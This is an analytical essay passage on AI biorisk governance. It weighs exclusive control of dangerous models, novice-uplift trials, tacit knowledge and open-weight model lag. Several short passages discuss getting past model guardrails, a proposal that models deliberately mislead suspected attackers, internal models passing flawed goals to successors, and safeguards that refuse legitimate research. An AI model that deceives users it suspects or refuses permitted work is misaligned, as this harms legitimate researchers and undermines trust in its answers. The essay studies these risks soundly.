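Spreading a capability can also help plotters. The forum essay *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups* argues that as more people get AI hacking tools, a plot needs fewer participants to disrupt important computer systems at a critical moment. This is a fair objection to treating wide access as a safeguard. But disrupting a government is easier than replacing it, and people who wanted to stop the plot would have the same tools.

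Forethought strongly advises against giving only one actor access to dangerous capabilities. It recommends limiting access to several trusted parties, such as auditors, government AI institutes and members of both the executive and the legislature, and having more than one of them monitor how the capabilities are used. It adds that denying everyone access is safe only if nobody can get around the model's guardrails, because otherwise the first insider to do so becomes the single holder.

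### Less warning for everyone outside

A temporary monopoly that begins with a company withholding its own model has another drawback. The AI forecaster Eli Lifland argues in *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) that a company shouldn't delay public release unless it also slows development and internal use.

He argues that because AI companies use one model to help build the next, an internal model that serves the wrong goals, or the goals of only a few people, can pass them on to its successor. A safety test just before the successor's public release would then come too late. Legislators, journalists and independent researchers would know only the older public models and would have less time to react. *Model access for third parties*, a forum post about this gap between internal and public models, ranks withholding a model entirely as the most severe of the gap's likely causes, ahead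 of delaying its release.

Claude Mythos Preview is an example of how a gap can open between a developer's access to a model and everyone else's. Anthropic made the model available to its own staff on 24 February 2026, according to the forum thread *joanv's shortform*. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* records that Anthropic published its assessment six weeks later, on 7 April. Anthropic then limited outside access to partners working on defensive cybersecurity, though *The Day After Mythos* reports that a private group of researchers and enthusiasts also gained access without permission. In about June, Lifland counted four months without a public release. He guesses that sharing a model only with partners loses most of the benefit of a public release.

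Lifland's argument is weaker against withholding a model for a short time to prevent a biological attack. He thinks delay probably reduces misuse in the near term, has an unclear effect over roughly one to five years, and is probably harmful after that. He thought Mythos-level models posed quite a low risk of catastrophe, so he saw little to gain from withholding Mythos, but he accepts that later models may involve real trade-offs. He also admits that public release helps rival developers speed up their AI research, which he thinks is plausibly its biggest drawback.

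### Checks on a holder

Supporters of a single holder can reply that institutions restrain powerful organisations all the time. Forethought suggests that the holder could record every use of its models, require several people to approve any use without safeguards, and divide development among teams so that nobody could tamper with a model alone. It also suggests that an independent board, courts, and legislators from all the major parties could oversee the holder, and that the law could protect employees who report abuse.

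A determined leader might remove some of these checks. Forethought still expects them to help, because changing a contract or a system of shared authority requires the agreement of other people, who can resist. It also thinks many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. A check may therefore deter them even if they could defeat it with effort.

Rules that a company writes for itself are less reassuring. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* accuses the company of breaking its own safety policy. The accusation depends on whether giving the model to outside organisations counted as a "public release", a term the policy doesn't define. Users in the joanv thread also asked whether Anthropic's February risk report should have covered Mythos, though one conceded that the danger may not yet have been clear. If these were breaches,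 they were small. But Anthropic wrote the rule and was also the first to interpret it. A single holder that supervised itself would be in the same position, with much more at stake.

*Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, argues that decisions about releasing such powerful models are "more than one company's responsibility". In the short term, it calls for more openness about what the models can do, without necessarily making them widely available. That openness would help with the loss of warning that worries Lifland, but one organisation would still have the power to act.

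### Several keyholders

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains the most concrete plan for dividing that power. It proposes one AI project with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt its model parameters and give each founding member a part, so that nobody could unlock them unless six of the nine agreed. The leaders of every founding member would also have a kill switch for the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States.

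Under the six-of-nine rule, if each government independently had a 10% chance of supporting an abusive use, the chance of six or more agreeing to it would be about 0.006%, compared with 10% for one government acting alone. The rule would also block some good uses. If each government had a 30% chance of wrongly refusing an urgent vaccine project, there would be about a 27% chance that at least four would refuse, which is enough to block it. In practice, the governments' decisions would not be independent. Several of the nine rely on American protection and might find it hard to refuse an American request, so the real chance of abuse would be higher.

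The keys also protect a model only while it is stored. Once the project decrypts the model to run it, whoever controls the data centre may be able to misuse it, which is why the kill switches matter. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Releasing the parameters, deploying a model or changing its basic goals would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six founding members. Forethought argues that giving other countries influence over a few decisions would secure most of the benefits of an international project without much bureaucracy. Weapons-related biological research inside the project would have to be one of those decisions, since the United States could otherwise approve it alone.

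This 2026 plan tentatively favours a monopoly, at least a short one, provided that no single country controls it. The 2024 note, from the same organisation, tentatively leaned the other way on much the same trade-off. One of the plan's main concerns is that a monopoly would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. According to the plan, an international project would probably be more legitimate than an American one and constrain each country better, but it would also be slower and perhaps harder to secure.

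The plan's precedent is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* calls it proof that countries can jointly build a strategically important technology. Intelsat is weaker evidence that they could jointly guard a dangerous one, because a communications network becomes more useful to its owners when more people use it.

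### A monopoly on biology alone

Another way to avoid giving the holder political power, and the most promising, is to make only the biological capability exclusive. Biology is of limited use in a coup, although someone could use the threat of a pathogen as blackmail. Forethought names military, cyber and strategic abilities as the most relevant to coups, and would normally share the strategic ones widely. If everyone else had advanced AI for everything except dangerous biology, they could use it to watch the holder. The public would also see how capable AI was becoming in other fields, which answers much of Lifland's worry.

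One company already practices this kind of separation. Withholding Mythos Preview denied the public all of its abilities, whereas the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 leaves that model's other abilities available. Lifland thinks refusals can reduce biological risk more easily than cyber risk without hurting defenders. That seems too optimistic, given how much legitimate research Fable 5's safeguards have blocked.

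The separation is much harder to maintain across several companies. A general model that is very good at science will usually be good at biology too, so a second developer could end the monopoly without trying to. A government could require every other developer to block dangerous biology, but each company would still have employees who could use its model without the block, so ten developers would mean ten holders. If the government instead forbade the others to build models that capable, the holder would also have a monopoly on everything else such a model can do, including strategy and hacking, and the danger of a coup would return.

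Specialised biological design tools are the main exception. A model that only designs proteins or genomes can't be used to plan a coup, so a government could reserve an especially dangerous new one for a single laboratory without giving it much political power. Reserving it would not restrict the many tools already in circulation, or general models that become able to do the same work.

A restriction that starts with biology may also spread to other subjects. In comments on *Model access for third parties*, a researcher who works on controlling AI systems complains that cybersecurity safeguards have been a huge problem for their work, and that Fable's safeguards cause unwanted refusals across a broader range of it. Such researchers would be among the best placed to notice if a holder's models were unsafe.

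Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes a further restriction from Anthropic's safety document for the model. Anthropic limits how well Claude helps with developing advanced language models, including designing the chips that run them. The company says this is because recent models can speed up their own development, a real safety concern. But according to the same passage, Anthropic's terms of service already forbid customers to use Claude to build competing models, so the safeguard also protects its business. A company with exclusive rights to dangerous biological capabilities would have similar reasons to define "dangerous" broadly, and someone else would need the authority to overrule it.

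## Does AI make more people able to build a biological weapon?

The dangers of letting one actor monopolize these AI capabilities might be worth accepting if the monopoly kept many people from becoming able to build a biological weapon. But even a perfect monopoly prevents little if AI makes few additional people able to build one.

Bostrom's guess of one in a million would mean that 8,000 people in the world want to carry out a catastrophic attack. Suppose eight of them could do it with the internet and other ordinary resources. Restricting AI would not make those eight any less dangerous. If an AI model would double the number who could carry out an attack, keeping it from all 8,000 would stop eight more people from becoming capable. If the model would raise the number by only a tenth, exclusive control would stop less than one person on average.

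The evidence on how much AI helps people build biological weapons seems contradictory. Leading models answer difficult virology questions better than most virologists. But in the largest trial so far, beginners with AI were no more likely to complete the laboratory work than beginners with only the internet.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran that trial between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with minimal laboratory experience were randomly assigned to two groups. One group, of 76 people, could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 people could use both the internet and the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers switched off. The trial therefore tested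 how much the models could help a beginner more than how much help their developers would normally allow.

Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before learning which group they were in. They then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with a goal for each task but no instructions on how to reach it. Three core tasks modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a low-risk virus that cannot reproduce on its own. Scientists who didn't know who had used AI judged the results. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

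| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The researchers chose the bottom row in advance as their main measure. Four people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). With numbers that small, one or two lucky participants could have reversed the order.

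The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. At the much lower rates they found, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

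The researchers later combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and about an 85% chance that it is above one, meaning that AI helps. The trial can't show that AI made no difference, but it is weak evidence of a modest benefit and somewhat better evidence against a very large one.

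A modest benefit on each task could still add up over a long project. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of five independent steps, it would multiply the chance of completing all five by more than five. The uncertainty would also compound. At the bottom of the interval for one task, AI would cut the overall chance by more than three-quarters, and at the top it could multiply a very small chance by about 120. The benefits don't seem to have compounded this way in the trial itself. For all three core tasks together, the same statistical model estimated a benefit of 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

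Other results also suggested that AI helped. Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62% of those without, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Across the whole AI group, people succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group did better on 21 of them. An attacker with a year instead of eight weeks might turn such partial progress into success.

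Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The AI group's confidence in AI fell between the second week and the eighth, while the group without access became more convinced that it would have helped them. Using the models more did not predict success at growing cells. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong.

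The trial left out several of the hardest parts of building a weapon. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, and the participants did not have to hide what they were doing. The virus was simpler to make than influenza, and nobody had to test a weapon or release it. Real attackers might, however, do better than these volunteers, who could not study outside their sessions. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems and had a co-author on the trial, notes that many people are slow to learn to use AI well. METR also stresses that the trial directly tested only the threat of a novice doing laboratory work they could not do without AI.

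### Bad advice or clumsy hands

In November 2026, researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks from AI, published evidence for a different explanation of the result from the one many people had accepted. Those people took the result as proof that tacit knowledge still protects the public, because they thought the models had given the participants good instructions that they lacked the skill to follow. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task.

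Before starting the lab work for that task, participants had to work out on a computer which materials to combine, and how. According to the original count, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials asked for the right ones, but only 12 of them completed the task. It looked as though the other 44 had a good plan but failed at the lab work.

However, many of the 56 had requested several candidates that happened to include the right ones, and some of them then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 of the 60 people used the wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the right combination with the wrong method. Only 29 people reached the hands-on work with a plan that could have succeeded.

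Twelve successes out of 56 is 21%, while 12 out of 29 is 41%. On the new count, a good part of the blame therefore shifts from the participants' manual skill to the advice they were following. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, similarly says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". This distinction matters for the future because a new model can quickly correct bad advice but can't improve anyone's manual skill.

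The 41% is an upper estimate of how many of these beginners could have done the hands-on work with correct instructions. The 29 people who came up with a workable plan were probably more careful or better informed than the other 31, who might have failed at the hands-on work even with correct instructions. If all 31 had failed, the success rate among the 60 would be 20%.

On the upper estimate, correct advice would have raised the number of people in the AI group who completed this task from 12 (16%) to about 25 (32%), compared with 18% of the internet group. But only 18% of the AI group managed to produce the virus, so better advice on assembling DNA could not have raised the share completing all three core tasks above 18%. The reanalysis doesn't establish why people failed to produce the virus. It also covers only the AI group, so it can't show whether AI led to more or fewer planning mistakes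 than ordinary internet research.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes the team found in earlier models, and that they handle badly written questions better. They therefore think a new trial could find more uplift. That seems likely, although even if a model gives the right answer in a test, a beginner still has to ask for it and act on it.

### Biology on a computer

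AI helps novices much more when the whole task is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on problems from eight sets of biology questions and exercises, the longest of which allowed up to 13 hours. Some novices could use only the internet, and others could also use several AI models, most from the same mid-2025 generation that Active Site used. AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

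Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Their accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high.

On three of the four sets with an expert score, novices with AI did better than experts who had the internet but no AI. This comparison may overstate the novices' advantage, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The results for the written and multiple-choice questions also come from just ten people without scientific backgrounds, who alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 participants had scientific training and could program, and most of them did a single long exercise.

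AI did not improve scores on one exercise, a long virology design problem. People scored 58% without AI and 53% with it, though the result is less reliable because Zhang and colleagues accidentally left out part of the instructions. They suspect AI didn't help because everyone received the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. If they are right, much of AI's benefit to novices in the other exercises came from help finding the right information, and an attacker who already had that information would gain less.

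The best-known of the eight sets is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virology experiments. Test-takers must pick every correct statement from a list, which makes the answers hard to guess. Novices with only the internet scored 5%, experts 22%, and novices with AI 28%. The latest models score 55% to 61% on their own, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took the test by spring 2025.

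On most of the question sets that Zhang and colleagues used, the best model did better alone than when a novice was using it. The novices evidently didn't get all the help the model could give, perhaps because they doubted correct answers or asked poor questions. That gap may close as people learn how to use AI or when to trust it, even if the models don't improve.

These tests leave out the physical work and some of the intellectual work. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in technical language. A beginner with a failed experiment must notice what matters, describe it, and recognise a wrong answer. This may explain why similar models helped novices so much with test questions but so little in a laboratory.

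Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They suggest that a plausible but misleading answer might stop an attacker more effectively than a refusal, because an attacker who is refused knows to try somewhere else. The Active Site trial shows that bad advice can waste weeks. But a model that deliberately misled suspected attackers would also mislead any vaccine researcher it mistook for one, and the researcher might not find out until an experiment failed.

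### People who already have some skill

Developers' own findings from 2026 are more worrying, particularly for users who aren't complete beginners. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

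Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In June, it reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5, but said the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic thinks Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gives limited help to people who couldn't otherwise make such weapons. If these judgements are right, the strongest case for restriction applies to only a few of the most capable models.

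According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, OpenAI said in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 was "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this later model meaningfully helped experts with tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses, though the experts still had to make up for its weaknesses in judgement and perspective.

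These findings are more recent than the Active Site trial but less precise. "Meaningfully help" has no number attached, so it could describe a 20% improvement in someone's chances or a tenfold one. Developers also have reason to treat doubtful cases as dangerous, because underestimating a model could be disastrous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it said it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift".

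Outsiders are unlikely to be able to repeat the most important tests. The LessWrong *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* stresses that Anthropic's judgement on CB-2 depends heavily on evaluations that take a lot of human labour. As far as the reviewers know, the newest automated test for that threshold dates from the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in May.

Anthropic's conclusion about CB-1 is compatible with the Active Site trial, which used models from a year earlier. The trial's participants had very little laboratory experience, whereas CB-1 concerns people with a basic technical background. Transformer describes exercises in which experts tried to get Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to help them plan biological attacks. Models generally made experts faster but confused novices, because the answers were flattering, lacked detail and showed poor strategic judgement.

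Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed still worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. A disgruntled virologist could pass the checks for vetted access, whereas if only one actor had the capability, no virologist outside its staff could use it. However, there are far fewer virologists than novices, so exclusive control would keep the capability from a much smaller group of potential attackers, many of whom could already do a good deal without it.

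### How much protection tacit knowledge gives

If models keep improving, their advice will eventually be good enough for building a biological weapon, and any remaining protection will come from the difficulty of the physical work. Researchers disagree about how difficult that work is.

In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera multiplies the chances of successive steps, as Sandberg and Nelson did. If a plan has seven steps that each have a 50% chance of working, the whole plan has less than a 1% chance. She thinks that AI helps a lot with planning, but that most of the difficult steps are physical and specific to the organism. Those steps require equipment, practical skill and intuition from years of solving problems in a laboratory. She adds that even the basic tasks in Active Site's trial, which fewer than 8% of people completed, are only a fraction of the work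 needed to build a weapon.

Olvera assumes the attacker gets one attempt at each step, whereas Active Site's participants could try as often as they liked. Someone with five independent attempts at each of the seven steps would have about an 80% chance of completing them all. But repeated attempts are rarely independent, because a person who doesn't understand why an experiment failed is likely to make the same mistake again. Repetition also takes time and materials, and makes an accident or detection more likely. Still, her argument is much weaker for a patient attacker with an assistant that can explain each failure.

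*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written by Jia, Bostock and Mak for SecureBio, takes nearly the opposite view. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. People can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. Learning to follow a procedure correctly and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Only the hardest skill, diagnosing problems that nobody has documented, takes years to acquire.

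Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real obstacle, but they think the simplest route to biological misuse doesn't require it. As evidence that ordinary people can acquire the basic skills, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international engineering biology competition each year. Most of those people had teachers, which a secret attacker would lack. The simplest route to some harm may also be much easier than a route to killing 100,000 people, so the argument about basic skills is less convincing for an attack on that scale.

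The Active Site trial supports each side on different tasks. Growing cells was thought to depend on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the people without AI taught themselves to do it in eight weeks. That fits Jia and colleagues' account. But only 12% of the same group produced the virus, even though Active Site gave them the laboratory and all the materials. That result is closer to what Olvera would expect.

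Troubleshooting lies between the two positions. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a dangerous virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. A scientist has to work out what went wrong in one experiment and fix it in the next, which a textbook can't teach. SecureBio's Jasper Götting, who helped develop the virology test, was surprised that an AI model could troubleshoot so well without laboratory experience. He told Transformer that people may call such knowledge tacit because they need years of experience to connect and remember so many scattered facts. A model can retain those facts without that experience, so if Götting is right, AI could supply part of what Olvera means by intuition.

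A lack of skill may not be what prevents most attacks. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, and almost none of the recipients ever attack anyone. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University concludes that having the skills doesn't necessarily make a person want to use a biological weapon. But people who spend years earning a doctorate have careers to lose and colleagues who know them, and an AI model could help people who have neither. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns of this risk, saying that AI gives intelligence to people who are malicious but otherwise average.

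### What the forecasters got wrong

Before anyone knew the trial's results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median predictions for the share of people who would complete all three core tasks were:

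| Group | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| All 77 forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The typical forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate. The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

The virologists' predictions were furthest from the actual rates, mostly because they greatly overestimated what beginners could do even without AI. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the work was when they started. Their overestimate counts against the idea that experts exaggerate the difficulty of their own craft. But the virologists' median predictions with and without AI imply that AI would multiply the rate by only 1.3, which is very close to the trial's later estimate for the three core tasks. The superforecasters' medians imply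 a doubling. The groups were small, so these comparisons are rough.

The errors are a reason to distrust confident predictions of uplift, including predictions that the next generation of models will greatly increase it. But experts may not always guess too high. Parry and colleagues note that AI models have improved on written tests faster than most forecasters expected.

The forecasters became only somewhat less worried when they learned the results. The survey asked how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The results surprised nearly everybody, but estimates didn't fall further partly because most of the forecasters' concern seems to rest on things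 the trial didn't test.

### What a new trial would have to find

No public laboratory trial appears to have tested 2026 models yet. Active Site says it will repeat its study, and METR would like such trials about every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR considers the shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place.

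After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters expected only 7% of people with AI to complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues also asked about more alarming results. If 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it, the median forecast probability of a major outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the people with AI succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. The fivefold increase in laboratory success in the first scenario roughly doubled the estimated risk, presumably because an attacker would still need materials, secrecy and a reason to do it.

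METR says the first trial's baseline would help people interpret a larger effect, such as an uplift of 15 percentage points. A repeat with about 100 people in each group would very probably detect a rise of that size, from 5% to 20%. But a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as Active Site recruited, to have a 90% chance of detecting a smaller effect, such as a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. Another small trial that found no significant difference would therefore barely change the argument.

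To test the case for exclusive control, a new trial would also need to compare people using the strongest restricted model with people using the best open-weight one. Active Site compared AI with the internet, but restricting the best model would not take away the models that anyone can already download. If 20% of people with the restricted model and 5% of those with the open-weight model completed the core tasks, keeping the restricted model from the public would keep many beginners from gaining those skills. If both groups reached 20%, AI would have made more people capable, but restricting the strongest model would come too late to prevent that. If a large trial found that both groups stayed near 5%, there would be little reason to restrict the model on account of beginners.

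Even that last result would not settle the question for trained biologists. METR recommends piloting trials with experts now, but expects them to be substantially harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is difficult to define when nobody has done the work before. Researchers would also have to test whether AI helps with dangerous work without asking skilled people to do that work. The most useful trial for deciding whether to deny vetted scientists access to a restricted model may therefore be one in which participants work on harmless laboratory problems that are new to them, and half of the participants have the model.

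## Could one actor keep the capability to itself?

Even if a trial found that the strongest restricted model helps people much more than any model they can download, exclusive control would prevent misuse only while that difference lasted. The holder could lose exclusive control in five ways. Another developer could build an equally capable model, or someone could publish one for download. Falling costs could let much smaller organisations build one. A thief could copy the holder's parameters, and people with permission to use the model could give others access.

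The monopoly lasts only as long as none of the five routes ends it. If each route independently had a 10% chance of ending it in a given year, the monopoly would have a 59% chance of surviving the first year and a 7% chance of surviving five. Closing one route would raise the five-year figure only to 12%. The real chances differ widely, however. Rivals routinely catch up with leading AI models, but there was no confirmed public case of stolen parameters as of the end of 2025.

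### Rival developers

In May 2026, four American companies had models of roughly equal ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's best model scored 159, and the best from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 157. The margins of error overlap, so none of the four had a clear lead in public. One may have had a larger lead in private, because the index can miss unreleased models.

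If the US government wanted a single holder, it would have to stop at least three of these companies. It could try to do that by law at home, but not in China. In June, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported excitement in Silicon Valley that it could match models like Claude Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks on its own. Opus 4.8 was only about a month old, so matching it would have put Z.ai almost level with Anthropic.

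The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated GLM-5.2 less favorably. It judged the model similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months old by then, and similar in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. A lead of four to six months is still short for an actor that wants to keep a capability to itself for years.

### How far behind open-weight models are

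Z.ai's model matters more to a would-be monopolist than a rival's closed model would, because no one can recall it. Epoch AI has the most careful estimate of how long open-weight models take to catch up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The average gap was four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This counts the open model as having caught up if it scores higher in just 5% of statistical resamples. If its central score has to be higher, the gap grows to six months.

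A four-month gap between open-weight models and the frontier is slightly longer than the three months Epoch AI found for January 2023 to October 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the gap at less than a year and says it has narrowed since January 2025. The safest reading is that open-weight models have stayed within a year of the frontier and show no sign of failing to keep up.

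Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. Leading companies also sometimes withhold their best models. The second reason matters for a single holder because its lead would begin when its own staff first had the capability. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, but the public didn't get Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with extra safeguards, until June. Counting from February instead of June adds more than three months to Anthropic's lead over its imitators.

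A holder that sold no access to its model might keep its lead even longer, because rivals could not train their own models on its answers. A head start of one or two years therefore seems possible, but this is a guess because nobody has tried such secrecy with a modern language model.

The lag also varies by subject. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests both kinds of model on hacking tasks, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings, gives six to seven months for cyber ability as of October 2026, and about seven for understanding photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

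Some developers of open-weight models delay release when they are worried. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the parameters of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and gave selected security partners access first. Two weeks is enough to fix some software, but it would do almost nothing for vaccine development. By late October, Epoch AI had shown that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

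### Looking for a lag in biology

None of these figures measures capability in biology. A model that is four months behind overall could be much further behind in virology, or hardly behind at all.

The narrowest gap comes from a test that OpenAI ran in August 2025, before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk, and that open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The best models were all within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. With so many models scoring alike, the test may be too coarse to separate them, so the small gap does not show that the open models were only days or weeks behind.

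The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports more recent results from SaferAI, a safety non-profit, which put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. This estimate is the closest thing to a published lag in biology, but it combines biology with cyber, and The Next Web took it from another news report. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it received in SaferAI's tests.

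*BioStudyBench*, from October 2026, tests ordinary research skill on 25 tasks drawn from biomedical studies that appeared after the models' training. A model passes if its answer agrees with the published one. *BioStudyBench* (2026) reports these average pass rates for four closed and four open-weight models:

| Models | From prior knowledge alone | With data and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 40% | 89% |
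| Open-weight | 26% | 70% |

The averages depend on which models the researchers picked. With data and tools, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, passed 81% of the tasks, behind GPT-6 Astra at 95% but ahead of the closed GPT-6 Luna at 75%. The 14-point gap at the top could still matter to someone doing hard research. But nobody can tell how many months that gap represents without scores from older models, and analysing a biomedical dataset is very different from making a weapon.

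SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* also gives a lag of about four months, which matches Epoch AI's general figure, but it does not show that the number comes from biology tests. SecureBio itself tested whether models refuse questions about dangerous biology. The most cautious closed models refused almost all of them, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. So whatever the lag, the open-weight model that ends a monopoly will probably answer many questions that the holder would have blocked.

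SecureBio has built a Bio Capabilities Index with the same method as Epoch AI's index, so someone should be able to estimate the lag in biology by repeating the day-by-day comparison with biology scores alone. Until someone does, a lag of several months is a reasonable assumption for written biological knowledge and a less reliable one for expert judgement.

### The same ability for less computing power

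Open-weight release ends a monopoly at once. Falling cost does it more gradually, by increasing the number of organisations that could build an equivalent model. Epoch AI's data include estimates of the computation used to train many models, so it is possible to compare a leading model with a later open-weight one of similar ability:

| Leading model and score | Later open-weight model and score | Time between them | Computation compared with the leading model |
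|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (126) | DeepSeek-V3 (133) | 21 months | About one-sixth |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142) | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version (142) | 3 months | About one-eighth |
| GPT-5 (150) | Kimi K2.5 (148) | Under 6 months | About one-eleventh |

In the earlier example of Toner's argument, the cost of a fixed capability fell tenfold every two years. The table shows a faster fall, but it exaggerates the trend. It compares different companies, some of which may have been more efficient all along, and the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Developers may also have trained the later models on answers from earlier ones. If an exclusive holder kept its model's answers private, imitators would have to do more of the work from scratch, and their costs would fall more slowly.

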